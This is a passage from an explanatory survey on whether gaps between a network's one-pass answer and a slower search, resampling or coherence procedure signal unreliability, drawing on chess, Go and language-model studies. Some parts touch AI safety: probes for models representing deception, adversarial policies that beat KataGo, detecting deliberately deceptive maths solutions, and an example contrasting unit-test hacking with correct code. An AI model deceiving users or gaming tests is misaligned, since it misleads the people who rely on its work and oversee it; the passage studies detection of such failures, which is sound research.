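Even if the gap passed this test, it would measure the reliability of the SAE, not of the language model's beliefs. The SAE is a separate tool that researchers apply to the model's activations. Its codes are not answers to the question the model is answering, unlike predictions read from the model's intermediate layers. A large gap could undermine a researcher's claim that the model is representing deception even when the model's answer is correct. The encoder could also read an activation perfectly when the model is about to state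 a falsehood.

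## What do comparisons of learned policies with explicit search show?

In a game-playing system, the fast answer is the system's own choice of move, so a gap between the fast and slow answers is a disagreement about which move to play. Some games have exact solutions for certain positions, so researchers can check whether the fast answer, the slow answer or both were wrong.

### Direct and amortized optimization

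The AI researcher Beren Millidge extended the idea of amortized inference to the choice of actions. A direct optimizer computes a good action on the spot, as a chess program does when it examines possible continuations before each move. An amortized optimizer learns a map from situations to actions, called a learned policy, from many solved cases and then applies it without searching. If R(x, a) scores action a in situation x, the two solve different problems:

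- direct: a*(x) = argmax over a of R(x, a), solved again for every x
- amortized: φ* = argmin over φ of E[L(a*(x), f_φ(x))], solved once over a whole dataset

Here f_φ is the policy network and L measures its distance from the solutions in the data. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best action under R, while the amortized optimizer only fits its dataset more closely. Its training objective therefore doesn't favor solutions far better than those in the data.

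Millidge applies this to AI alignment, arguing that a direct optimizer's safety depends almost entirely on its objective because more computation can take it arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. An amortized optimizer should stay near the behaviour in its training data, so developers can also control it through that data, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely. Millidge thinks amortized systems are likely to be much safer, but expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization. Millidge also counts step-by-step written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization.

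Commenters objected that a single forward pass might itself contain search, since nobody knows what architecture search requires. Millidge had acknowledged this possibility but thought that a fixed-length pass with no branching made powerful search difficult. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) gives the commenters some support, as it found signs of look-ahead inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. However, looking ahead in chess is far from pursuing arbitrary goals.

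Another commenter pointed out that the safety of an amortized system depends on where its training data come from. If a direct optimizer generates the data, they include its unwanted solutions, and the policy learns to produce them. The strongest game-playing systems train their policies this way.

### How search trains a policy

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, its forecast of the winner. Training repeats a loop:

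1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, and keep going until the path reaches a position not yet in the search tree. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts earlier visits, so it favours moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected.
2. Run the network on the new position and use its v to update Q for every move along the path.
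3. After 1,600 such simulations, turn the visit counts into a search policy, π ∝ N^(1/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly π favours the most-visited move.
4. Play a move drawn from π. When the game ends, record the winner, z.
5. Adjust the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

This procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, and the whole family is named after AlphaZero, the version for several games. The policy proposes moves, the search improves on them, and the policy then learns to match the result. The policy also improves the search. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a search guided by a policy network won 97% of games against plain tree search. The network halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of iterations in plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

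### Disagreement on one position

For a single position, the natural measure of the gap is

KL(search policy ‖ raw policy) = Σ π log(π/p),

where the raw policy is the network's output before any search. Suppose the network gives the same probabilities to three moves in two different positions, and the search then divides its visits as follows.

| Move | Raw policy | Search policy, position 1 | Search policy, position 2 |
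|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gap (nats) | | 0.03 | 1.40 |

In position 2, move C contributes 0.8 × log 8 = 1.66 nats, while A and B subtract 0.19 and 0.07. The search overturned the policy's first choice here but confirmed it in position 1.

Training reduces this gap directly, because the loss −Σ π log p equals the entropy of π plus KL(π ‖ p), and the network can't change the entropy of its target. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of chess without search, notes that this loss heavily penalizes a network for settling on one move where the search spread its visits over several. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ π), would be infinite whenever the policy gives nonzero probability to a move the search never visited.

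Unlike the amortization gap of a VAE, which measures a loss in the objective, the policy–search KL measures a change in preferences, which may not affect the result. If A and C both force a win in position 2, the gap is still 1.40 nats. The gap also depends on the temperature and the amount of search. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 squares the visit shares before rescaling them, which raises the gap in position 2 to 2.11 nats even though the visit counts are unchanged. Any threshold is therefore only meaningful for a fixed temperature and a fixed amount of search.

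### Playing strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The raw network, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. The raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

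Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without searching as it plays. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, estimate the chance of winning with each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

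| Chess player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Searchless transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

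Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The value-only players evaluate the position after each legal move. This single step of look-ahead accounted for between a fifth and a third of the gain.

The transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in online blitz games against humans but only 2,299 against bots. One possible explanation, according to Ruoss and colleagues, is that it makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots exploit more reliably than humans do. Memorization can't explain its puzzle results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in training. But the transformer remained 412 points below the engine it had learned from.

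Raw policies have continued to improve. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several kinds of tree search on the same set of networks. This isolates the contribution of the search, because agents that each train with their own search also end up with different networks.

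In continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as joint torques, the gap appears to matter much less. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, treat a policy network as an encoder. It outputs the mean and variance of a distribution over actions, which should maximize

J = E[Q(s, a)] − α KL(π ‖ prior),

where Q is a second network's estimate of future reward in state s and α sets the weight of the penalty. They compared an ordinary policy network with one that refines its output over five steps using the gradient of J. The iterative version matched or beat the ordinary one on every simulated walking and running task.

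To measure the amortization gap, Marino and colleagues ran further gradient ascent on the objective J at 100 random states. The gaps were small relative to J and had a negligible effect on a finished policy's performance. Better optimization helped mainly during training, by leading the agent to try more promising actions.

This contrast with board games may arise because the refinement steps use the same Q estimate throughout, while tree search evaluates new positions several moves ahead. The policy–search gap therefore includes corrections to the network's evaluation of the position as well as the error from answering in one pass. That could make it a more informative warning of unreliability than the amortization gap alone.

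### Does disagreement predict mistakes?

Chess endgames with few pieces have exact solutions. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela on every nontrivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows their combined counts for six types of four-piece endgame, which together cover about 20.6 million positions.

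| Network | Mistakes by raw policy | Mistakes after 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

With the strong network, the policy made 47,581 mistakes and search made only 714. Search therefore chose a correct move, and so a different one, in at least 46,867 of the positions that the policy got wrong. Flagging every position where the two choose different moves would catch at least 98.5% of the policy's mistakes with the strong network and at least 91.7% with the weak one.

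The totals don't show how many alarms would be false, because search can also replace one correct move with another. The strong policy erred in 0.23% of positions. If search replaced one correct move with another in a further 2%, only about one alarm in ten would indicate a mistake.

A gap between the policy and the search can also appear when the policy is right and the search is wrong. In one position, the pawn move d4 won and the king move Kb3 only drew. The policy gave d4 a slightly higher probability, but the value network rated Kb3 slightly higher. The search followed the value network through 1,600 simulations and settled on d4 only from about 2,700. In another position, the policy and the value network both favored a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to abandon it, so there would have been no gap to signal the error until then.

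Longer searches eventually fixed the chess errors that Haque and colleagues examined, but Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, found that this doesn't always happen in Go. They tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles with exact solutions. On the 22 hardest puzzles in their original form, its strong network found a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits (simulations) per move. As they kept doubling the visits, up to 102,400, the success rate rose further and then fell.

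In one puzzle, KataGo began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move as the search continued. In another, nearly all visits after 25,600 went to a losing move that the policy had considered unlikely. The policy and the search disagreed strongly in that second puzzle, and both were wrong. Husna and Müller found that the program gave winning and losing moves similar chances of success, so more search had little basis for telling them apart.

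A search can also produce a large gap by reinforcing the policy's preference. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. The policy had given a probability of 15.8% to one move and 7.4% to the move that starts the mate. The search devoted 92.5% of its effort to the first move and 7.4% to the second. These figures imply a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats, more than in the worked example where the search overturned the policy. Recording whether the preferred move changed, as well as the KL divergence, would help distinguish the two cases.

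Disagreement is most useful when the policy has learned a habit that is wrong for the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles that Leela's network gets right in a late layer but wrong in its final output. The search used in training gave the correct move the highest value in 99.5% of these puzzles. It took more search to play the correct move when starting from the final output than from the layer before, because the search first had to overcome the policy's preference.

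### Using the disagreement

KataGo already uses the gap to choose training positions. Its documentation describes "policy surprise weighting", which gives half of a game's total training weight equally to all fully searched positions and divides the other half in proportion to the KL divergence between raw policy and search target. In a game with only the two positions in the worked example, the surprising one would receive a weight of 1.48 and the other 0.52. The documentation lists this method among the larger improvements in KataGo's training. A false alarm does little harm here, since it only makes the network train on a position more often than necessary.

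KataGo also predicts a gap without running the search. During training, its network learns to predict the squared difference between its own short-term value estimate and the values that searches give over the next few turns. The predicted error is low in calm positions and rises sharply when a fight breaks out. During play, the search gives less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error. Together with a related change to how widely the search explores, this weighting added about 75 Elo points.

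A third method reuses errors found during the search. For each position in the tree, KataGo compares the network's value with the average value of the positions searched below it. It groups the differences by the local pattern of stones and subtracts 35% of a group's average error from later evaluations in that group. This added 30 to 60 points. If the network repeatedly overrates a tactic, finding the error once lets the search partly correct it elsewhere.

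These methods support using a gap to decide where more computation will help, which requires only that the search is usually better than the network. The evidence that a gap indicates an unfamiliar state is more indirect. Haque and colleagues found that, in one type of endgame, the policy erred more often at distances from checkmate that few positions share, and that search corrected all the errors at short distances. A gap would therefore have marked many of the rare positions. But they counted positions in the endgame database, not in Leela's training games, so rarity in their data is only a proxy for unfamiliarity. A complicated fight in Go can also raise KataGo's forecast error even when such fights are common in training.

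### When search shares the network's error

Tree search evaluates most positions with the value network, so it can inherit the network's mistakes. If the network rates a losing position at +0.8 and makes the same mistake about every position the search can reach from it, the average is still +0.8 after a million simulations. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports such value errors even in noughts and crosses, where an AlphaZero system sometimes predicted a loss in positions where its policy had chosen the winning move. A search that used those values could reject the winning move.

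Researchers have trained opponents to find these errors in Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and evaluates it as safe when the opponent can capture it. The attacker won 95.7% of games against a patched version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% against the standard version at 10 million visits per move.

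Further training reduced the weakness but did not remove it. KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training data, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the updated program at 65,536 visits. More search generally lowered the attackers' win rates, so it corrected some of the errors, but the program still chose losing moves even with enough search to play far above human level. In those positions, a small gap between policy and search would not have meant that the move was sound.

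Comparing successive searches gave some warning. In one game published on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated a 91% chance of winning at move 248 and less than 1% at move 250. The estimate returned to over 99% at move 254 and swung three more times before the capture. These swings show that at least some of the searches were badly wrong, although the position may already have been lost by then.

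*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests Leela by comparing the search's evaluation of a chess position with its evaluation after mirroring the position or playing a forced move, neither of which should change the expected result. Like the policy–search gap, this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It can also expose an error that the policy and the search share, which the gap can't, if the error differs between the two versions of the position.

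### When the optimized action is worse

A Go program can use the rules to determine exactly which position follows each move, but many planners rely on a learned model of what will happen. A stronger optimizer can then find actions that look good only because the model is wrong. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5, or about 2.5 with 100 actions. The estimated improvement grows as the planner searches more widely, but the true improvement is zero. If the actions with the most uncertain estimates are also worse than usual, planning leads to a worse choice than the learned policy would make without search.

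Marino and colleagues observed this problem in training. Their iterative optimizer produced larger overestimates of value than the ordinary policy network did, because it was better at finding actions that the Q estimate overrated. The usual defence trains two Q networks and takes the lower estimate, which is equivalent to

μ − βσ, with β = 1,

where μ is the mean of the two estimates and σ is half the difference between them. Marino and colleagues raised β to 2.5. If the two networks rate an action at 5 and 1, its penalized value falls from 1 to −2, while an action rated at 2 and 1.8 falls only from 1.8 to 1.65. This reduced the overestimates and made training more stable. Too large a β makes the estimates so pessimistic that learning suffers.

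Errors can also build up as a plan gets longer. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of how a game proceeds and uses it to search. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) compares values computed from real positions with values computed from positions the model predicts. The predicted positions became less accurate with each step, but in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the error in the averaged values levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging over many positions seems to limit the error, at least in games the model has learned well.

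When the policy and planner disagree, therefore, either the policy may have missed a better action or the planner may have exploited a flaw in the model. The planner's score is high in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Disagreement between independently trained value networks, such as the σ above, helps to distinguish them, as does trying the action and observing the result.

Training the policy on the planner's actions removes the disagreement in either case. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) describes ways to do this by minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and the planner in either direction, so that the planner starts from better proposals. If the planner was exploiting errors in the model, this training removes the disagreement but leaves the errors in place, as self-consistency training can also do.

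## What would count as a language model's own optimized belief?

A language model gives a fast answer as readily as a game-playing network does. If a question has options A to E, one pass through the network gives a probability for each letter. The optimized belief is harder to identify, because an ordinary language model has no separate decoder to hold fixed, no explicit posterior and no ELBO to show whether a revised answer is better than the original. Anyone who wants to measure a gap has to choose a slower procedure to stand in for the optimized belief. There are four main candidates:

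- Resampling: the model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, until its probabilities settle.
- Written reasoning: the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers.
- Mutual support: a search over many questions at once finds the set of answers that the model's probabilities favour most when each answer is judged in light of the others.
- Internal iteration: a specially designed network applies the same layers repeatedly until its internal state reaches a fixed point.

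Written reasoning can produce intermediate results that the fast answer never used, and internal iteration needs an unusual architecture. Resampling and mutual support need only an ordinary model's probabilities, and Bayesian theory predicts how their results should relate to the fast answer.

### In-context learning as amortized inference

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a prompt might list 50 flips of a biased coin and leave the model to predict the next one. A Bayesian would treat the coin's bias, θ, as a hidden cause and average over its posterior:

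p(next flip | flips so far) = ∫ p(next flip | θ) p(θ | flips so far) dθ.

Pretraining could teach a network to compute this average in one pass. The training text comes from many sources with different hidden properties, such as topic or task, and the network minimizes its prediction error by correctly weighting the possible values of these properties. In-context learning would then be amortized Bayesian inference, much like that of the networks scientists train on simulations. But a language model outputs only predictions, so there is usually no posterior over θ to compare with an MCMC run.

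### The martingale property

Predictions alone are enough for one test of coherence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, base their tests on the martingale property:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k.

The left side is the model's prediction for the next observation. The right side is its prediction for the observation k steps ahead, averaged over the observations it might generate in between. Those generated observations contain no new information about the world, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction.

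A coherent Bayesian must satisfy this property whenever the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable observations behave like independent draws from the same distribution given some hidden θ. The next observation and the one k steps ahead therefore have the same distribution for any given θ. Both predictions average over the same posterior for θ, so they are equal.

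Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. The order of the patients is arbitrary, so the model's prediction for a patient shouldn't depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

To see how the test works, suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives one of them, A, a probability of 0.60. The model samples one answer, adds it to the prompt and then gives a new probability.

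| Type of model | First belief in A | Belief after sampling A | Belief after sampling B | Average second belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Copying | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Drifting | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The gradual model updates as if it had already counted three A's and two B's. Its second belief in A averages 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60, so it passes. The drifting model fails because its average belief in A rises to 0.70 even though its only new input was its own output.

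The copying model also passes, although it repeats its first answer forever. It behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that every draw will give the same answer but unsure which one. So passing the test doesn't show that the model's confidence at the end of any single run is reasonable, or that A is the right answer.

If a model satisfies the martingale property, its settled belief, averaged over many runs, equals its first belief. So any gap between the fast answer and the resampled belief violates the property. With a VAE's amortization gap, the ELBO shows that the optimized belief is the better approximation, but resampling doesn't show whether 0.60 or 0.70 is the better belief.

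### Violations and their cost

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model 50 coin flips and had it generate more. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version in words, about invented patients with a symptom and a disease.

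The study calls these violations "introspective hallucinations", meaning that a model's average prediction changes because the model has queried itself. Unlike hallucination in the usual sense, this doesn't require the model to state anything false.

Longer runs may fail partly because small errors accumulate. Falck and colleagues note that if a model has probability p of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, that chance is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A long run of a language model's own outputs, unlike a long MCMC run, may therefore move away from the correct posterior.

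Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations are real but argue that they cost little. Their measure is log loss, the negative log of the probability that a model gave to what actually came next. If the data come from a Bayesian model with predictions bₜ, a language model with predictions qₜ has an average extra loss of

Σ KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ).

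With 256 observations in the prompt, the extra loss for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per coin flip and 0.039 bits for a symbol with four possible values. For the 14B version, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. For comparison, predicting a fair coin has a loss of 1 bit per flip. To rule out infinite losses, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each prediction.

They trace much of the incoherence to positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position. In the small transformers they trained, predictions depended on the order of the data with positional encoding but not without it.

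This suggests another slow answer, the average of a model's predictions over many orderings of the same examples. Chlon and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using 16 orderings of eight worked examples. Averaging lowered the log loss by only 0.0023 nat. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong under every ordering.

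These results support using language models as approximate Bayesian predictors, but they are averages, and a warning has to work for individual inputs.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Predicting coin flips is very different from how people use language models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. Their prompt tells a model to write a long list of answers to one question, one letter per line, drawing each answer from the model's own probabilities. Because every answer is a single letter, they could read the exact probabilities at each step instead of estimating them from samples.

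On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to the burn-in of an MCMC run, the early samples that statisticians discard. They suggest that the earlier answers summarize how uncertain the model is, and that it takes a few answers for this summary to have a steady effect. Settling is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

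The drift also depends on the prompt. The Llama prompt includes an instruction to draw each answer independently, without conditioning on earlier lines. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would show no drift, so the drift partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

Two changes reduced the drift. One was to put a few "seed answers" in the prompt, which the model had produced independently when asked the question in the ordinary way. The other was to fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss:

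1. Generate many lists of answers to the same question.
2. Average the model's probabilities over the lists at an early position, k₁, and a later one, k₂, both within the next six answers.
3. Treat the later average as a fixed target and adjust the weights to bring the earlier one closer to it, by minimizing the cross-entropy between them.

Fine-tuning thus trains the model to give its settled belief in its first answer, much as an encoder learns to predict the result of an optimization. Kim and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between any two positions is at most ε, the average drift in any quantity ranging from −1 to 1 is at most √(2ε). In their experiments, fine-tuning substantially reduced drift for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on all three benchmarks.

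The effect on answer quality was less clear. The table lists Llama's accuracy, then its calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and the share of answers it gets right.

| Procedure | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge (science) | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78.0%, 0.107 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 61.2%, 0.246 |
| Resampling, no seeds | 50.0%, 0.127 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 46.0%, 0.176 |
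| Resampling, five seeds | 78.0%, 0.197 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 61.2%, 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0%, 0.067 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 62.2%, 0.157 |

Without seeds, the resampled belief was much less accurate than the fast answer, so a large gap between them would often have meant that the slow procedure had gone wrong. The drift may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy, because the resampling prompt is also much longer and more complicated than the direct question.

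Seeds restored the accuracy, but they are samples of the fast answer. A seeded list can therefore agree with the fast answer just by continuing the seeds' pattern, which makes it a less independent check.

The fine-tuned Llama was better calibrated than the direct question on all three benchmarks with five seeds, but worse on two of them with one seed. For OLMo, fine-tuning with five seeds slightly lowered the calibration error but raised the log loss on every benchmark. The results for the fine-tuned models all use seeds, so they don't show how good the first answer is without seeds.

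Kim and colleagues caution that coherence is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration. They also note that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. Their drift figures are averages over questions, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to be wrong on the questions where its belief drifts most.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar test to written reasoning. It records a model's belief before and after reasoning, then uses linear regression to test whether the immediate belief predicts the change. A Bayesian's beliefs can change a lot, but the direction of the change shouldn't be predictable. Suppose beliefs of 0.8 typically rise to 0.9 and beliefs of 0.2 fall to 0.1. The slope is then 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The paper interprets a positive slope as entrenchment, because the reasoning tends to reinforce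 the starting belief. But a positive slope doesn't always mean the reasoning is at fault. If answers with an immediate belief of 0.8 are right 90% of the time, the immediate belief was too low and the reasoning corrected it.

### Answers that support one another

Resampling works on one question at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of answers to many questions that fit together. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels statements as true or false without any correct labels to learn from. It scores a set of labels by

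U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions).

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well a pretrained model can predict each label yᵢ for statement xᵢ when the prompt contains the others. The weight α sets its importance relative to logical consistency. The search then works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
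2. Pick another statement, or return to one that already has a label, and choose the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T decreases during the search.

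Accepting some worse labels early helps the search escape poor solutions. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The labels false, true, false, true score well because they don't contradict each other and all follow from one idea of harmlessness.

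When asked directly, the pretrained Llama models often did no better than chance on the benchmarks. After fine-tuning on the labels from the search, they reached 77.0% at judging solutions to maths problems and 90.9% at judging the truth of answers about common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% after fine-tuning on the correct labels. At judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, they reached 68.0% with the search's labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

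The gap between the fast and slow answers was therefore large, and the slow answers were much better. But some of that gap may reflect a misunderstanding of the task. A pretrained model has not learned to follow instructions, and labelled examples in the prompt show it what to do.

The search also has two typical failures. Without the consistency rule, it can give every statement the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless. It also finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing because nothing in the task pointed to that preference.

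### When the most coherent answers are wrong

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of such methods in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability, which is the log probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. They search for coherent sets with Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that repeatedly picks one question and resamples its answer given all the others. They compare the result to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state reached by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree.

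In one of their examples, a person has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. Otherwise, the person has either mustard or another sauce on burgers and either ketchup or another sauce on fries, and each of these four combinations has probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers. But taken separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more probable (0.35) than mayonnaise (0.3).

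The coherent pair is more likely to be entirely right, but it gets fewer answers right on average (0.6 out of two, instead of 0.7). The fast and slow answers disagree here even though the model's probabilities contain no error, because the two procedures optimize for different things. Sampling pairs in proportion to their probability, instead of choosing the most probable pair, would remove the gap. Mayonnaise would then appear on burgers 30% of the time, as in the fast answer.

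Qiu and colleagues tested Gibbs sampling with a small Llama model on sets of 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In preliminary runs the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, which they attribute to optimizing coherence too strongly. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers.

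Qiu and colleagues also tried coherence as a warning signal. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and others that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. The researchers then scored groups of about five related solutions together and subtracted the separate log probabilities from the joint one. The difference was larger for the honest solutions, so a large difference was a good sign here, unlike a large amortization gap. This is preliminary evidence that comparing separate and joint assessments can expose errors without labels.

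The most coherent answers can also reflect a concept other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods. One is similar to the search by Wen and colleagues but needs less compute, and it repeatedly relabels examples using the previous round's labels. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. On political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the statements' factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

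Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgements as to the maths. If the fast answer also follows political leaning, it will agree with the coherent set, and the gap will be small even though both are wrong.

Mutual support has another drawback as a check on a single answer, because the result depends on which other questions are in the set. The same fast answer could have a small gap in one set and a large gap in another.

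### What remains after training closes the gap

Training a model on its slow answer can remove the disagreement but leave the error, as it can in simulation-based inference and game playing. Suppose fine-tuning moves the drifting model's first belief in A from 0.60 to 0.70, and the belief no longer drifts. If A is right for 75% of such questions, the average log loss falls by about 0.04 nat. If A is right for only 60%, the original belief was perfectly calibrated and the loss rises by about 0.02 nat. The gap is zero in both cases, so a small gap after training may reflect a more consistent first answer without a more accurate one.

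The self-consistency loss of Kim and colleagues always treats the later belief as the target. That is reasonable if the later belief is more accurate, but resampling without seeds had poor accuracy, which gives reason for doubt. The search of Wen and colleagues raises the same issue. Fine-tuning a model on the search's labels should bring its fast answers closer to those labels, whether the task is judging truth or guessing someone's taste in poems. It made the model much more accurate at judging truth, but for the poems it would mostly have taught the model to repeat its own guesses. The researchers could distinguish these cases only because they had the correct labels.

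A warning system mainly needs confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's AUROC for this separation was 0.919 when asked directly and 0.942 after fine-tuning with five seeds, while OLMo's fell from 0.944 to 0.927. AUROC also rose for Llama and fell for OLMo on the other two benchmarks. These differences are small for tests of 100 to 200 questions, but they provide no evidence that greater coherence reliably makes confidence a better warning.

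Developers could keep one slow procedure out of training and use it only as a check. For example, a model fine-tuned to give consistent answers under resampling might still change its answer when its examples appear in a different order. Such a check would help only with errors that the two procedures don't share, and the MMLU results suggest that many errors persist under every ordering.

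## Do models that refine their answer internally show when it is unreliable?

Resampling adds a slow procedure to an ordinary language model from outside, but other networks have iteration built in. They apply the same layers to an internal state repeatedly until it stops changing, usually without leaving a written trace. The settled state is the network's optimized belief, and the state after a single step is its fast answer. Researchers can also track how the state settles, which may help them judge whether to trust the result.

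### Three designs with built-in refinement

An equilibrium model defines its internal state z through an equation, z* = f(x, z*), where x is the input. A state that solves it is called a fixed point, because applying f again leaves it unchanged. The simplest way to find one is to start from zero and repeat

zₜ₊₁ = f(x, zₜ).

For example, if f(x, z) = (x + z)/2 and x is 6, the state moves from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching 6.

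A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer, puts a similar loop inside a language model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters:

e = P(x), s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), p = C(sᵣ).

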